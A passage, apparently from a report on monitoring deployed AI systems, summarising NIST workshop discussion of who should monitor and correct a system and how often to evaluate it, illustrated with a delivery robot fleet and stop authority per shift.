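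### Who monitors, and how often

Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly discussed who can act. Rao and colleagues list as unsettled who should monitor an AI system, who should correct the problems found, and how to avoid placing the burden on users. Participants also noted that outside evaluations are often done only once and that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. For the delivery company, a practical minimum is to name one person on each shift with the authority to stop the fleet, and another who must review the monitor's misses.

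Participants did not agree on how often to evaluate a model either. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether the calendar or particular events should trigger a new evaluation, and when a company can stop evaluating a model. Numerical requirements help determine the frequency. A monitor that must report a stuck robot within 30 seconds has to check several times a minute, while a test for fleet-wide drift with a seven-day limit can run once a day. The full set of injected faults can be reserved for an update, a new district or a change of season.
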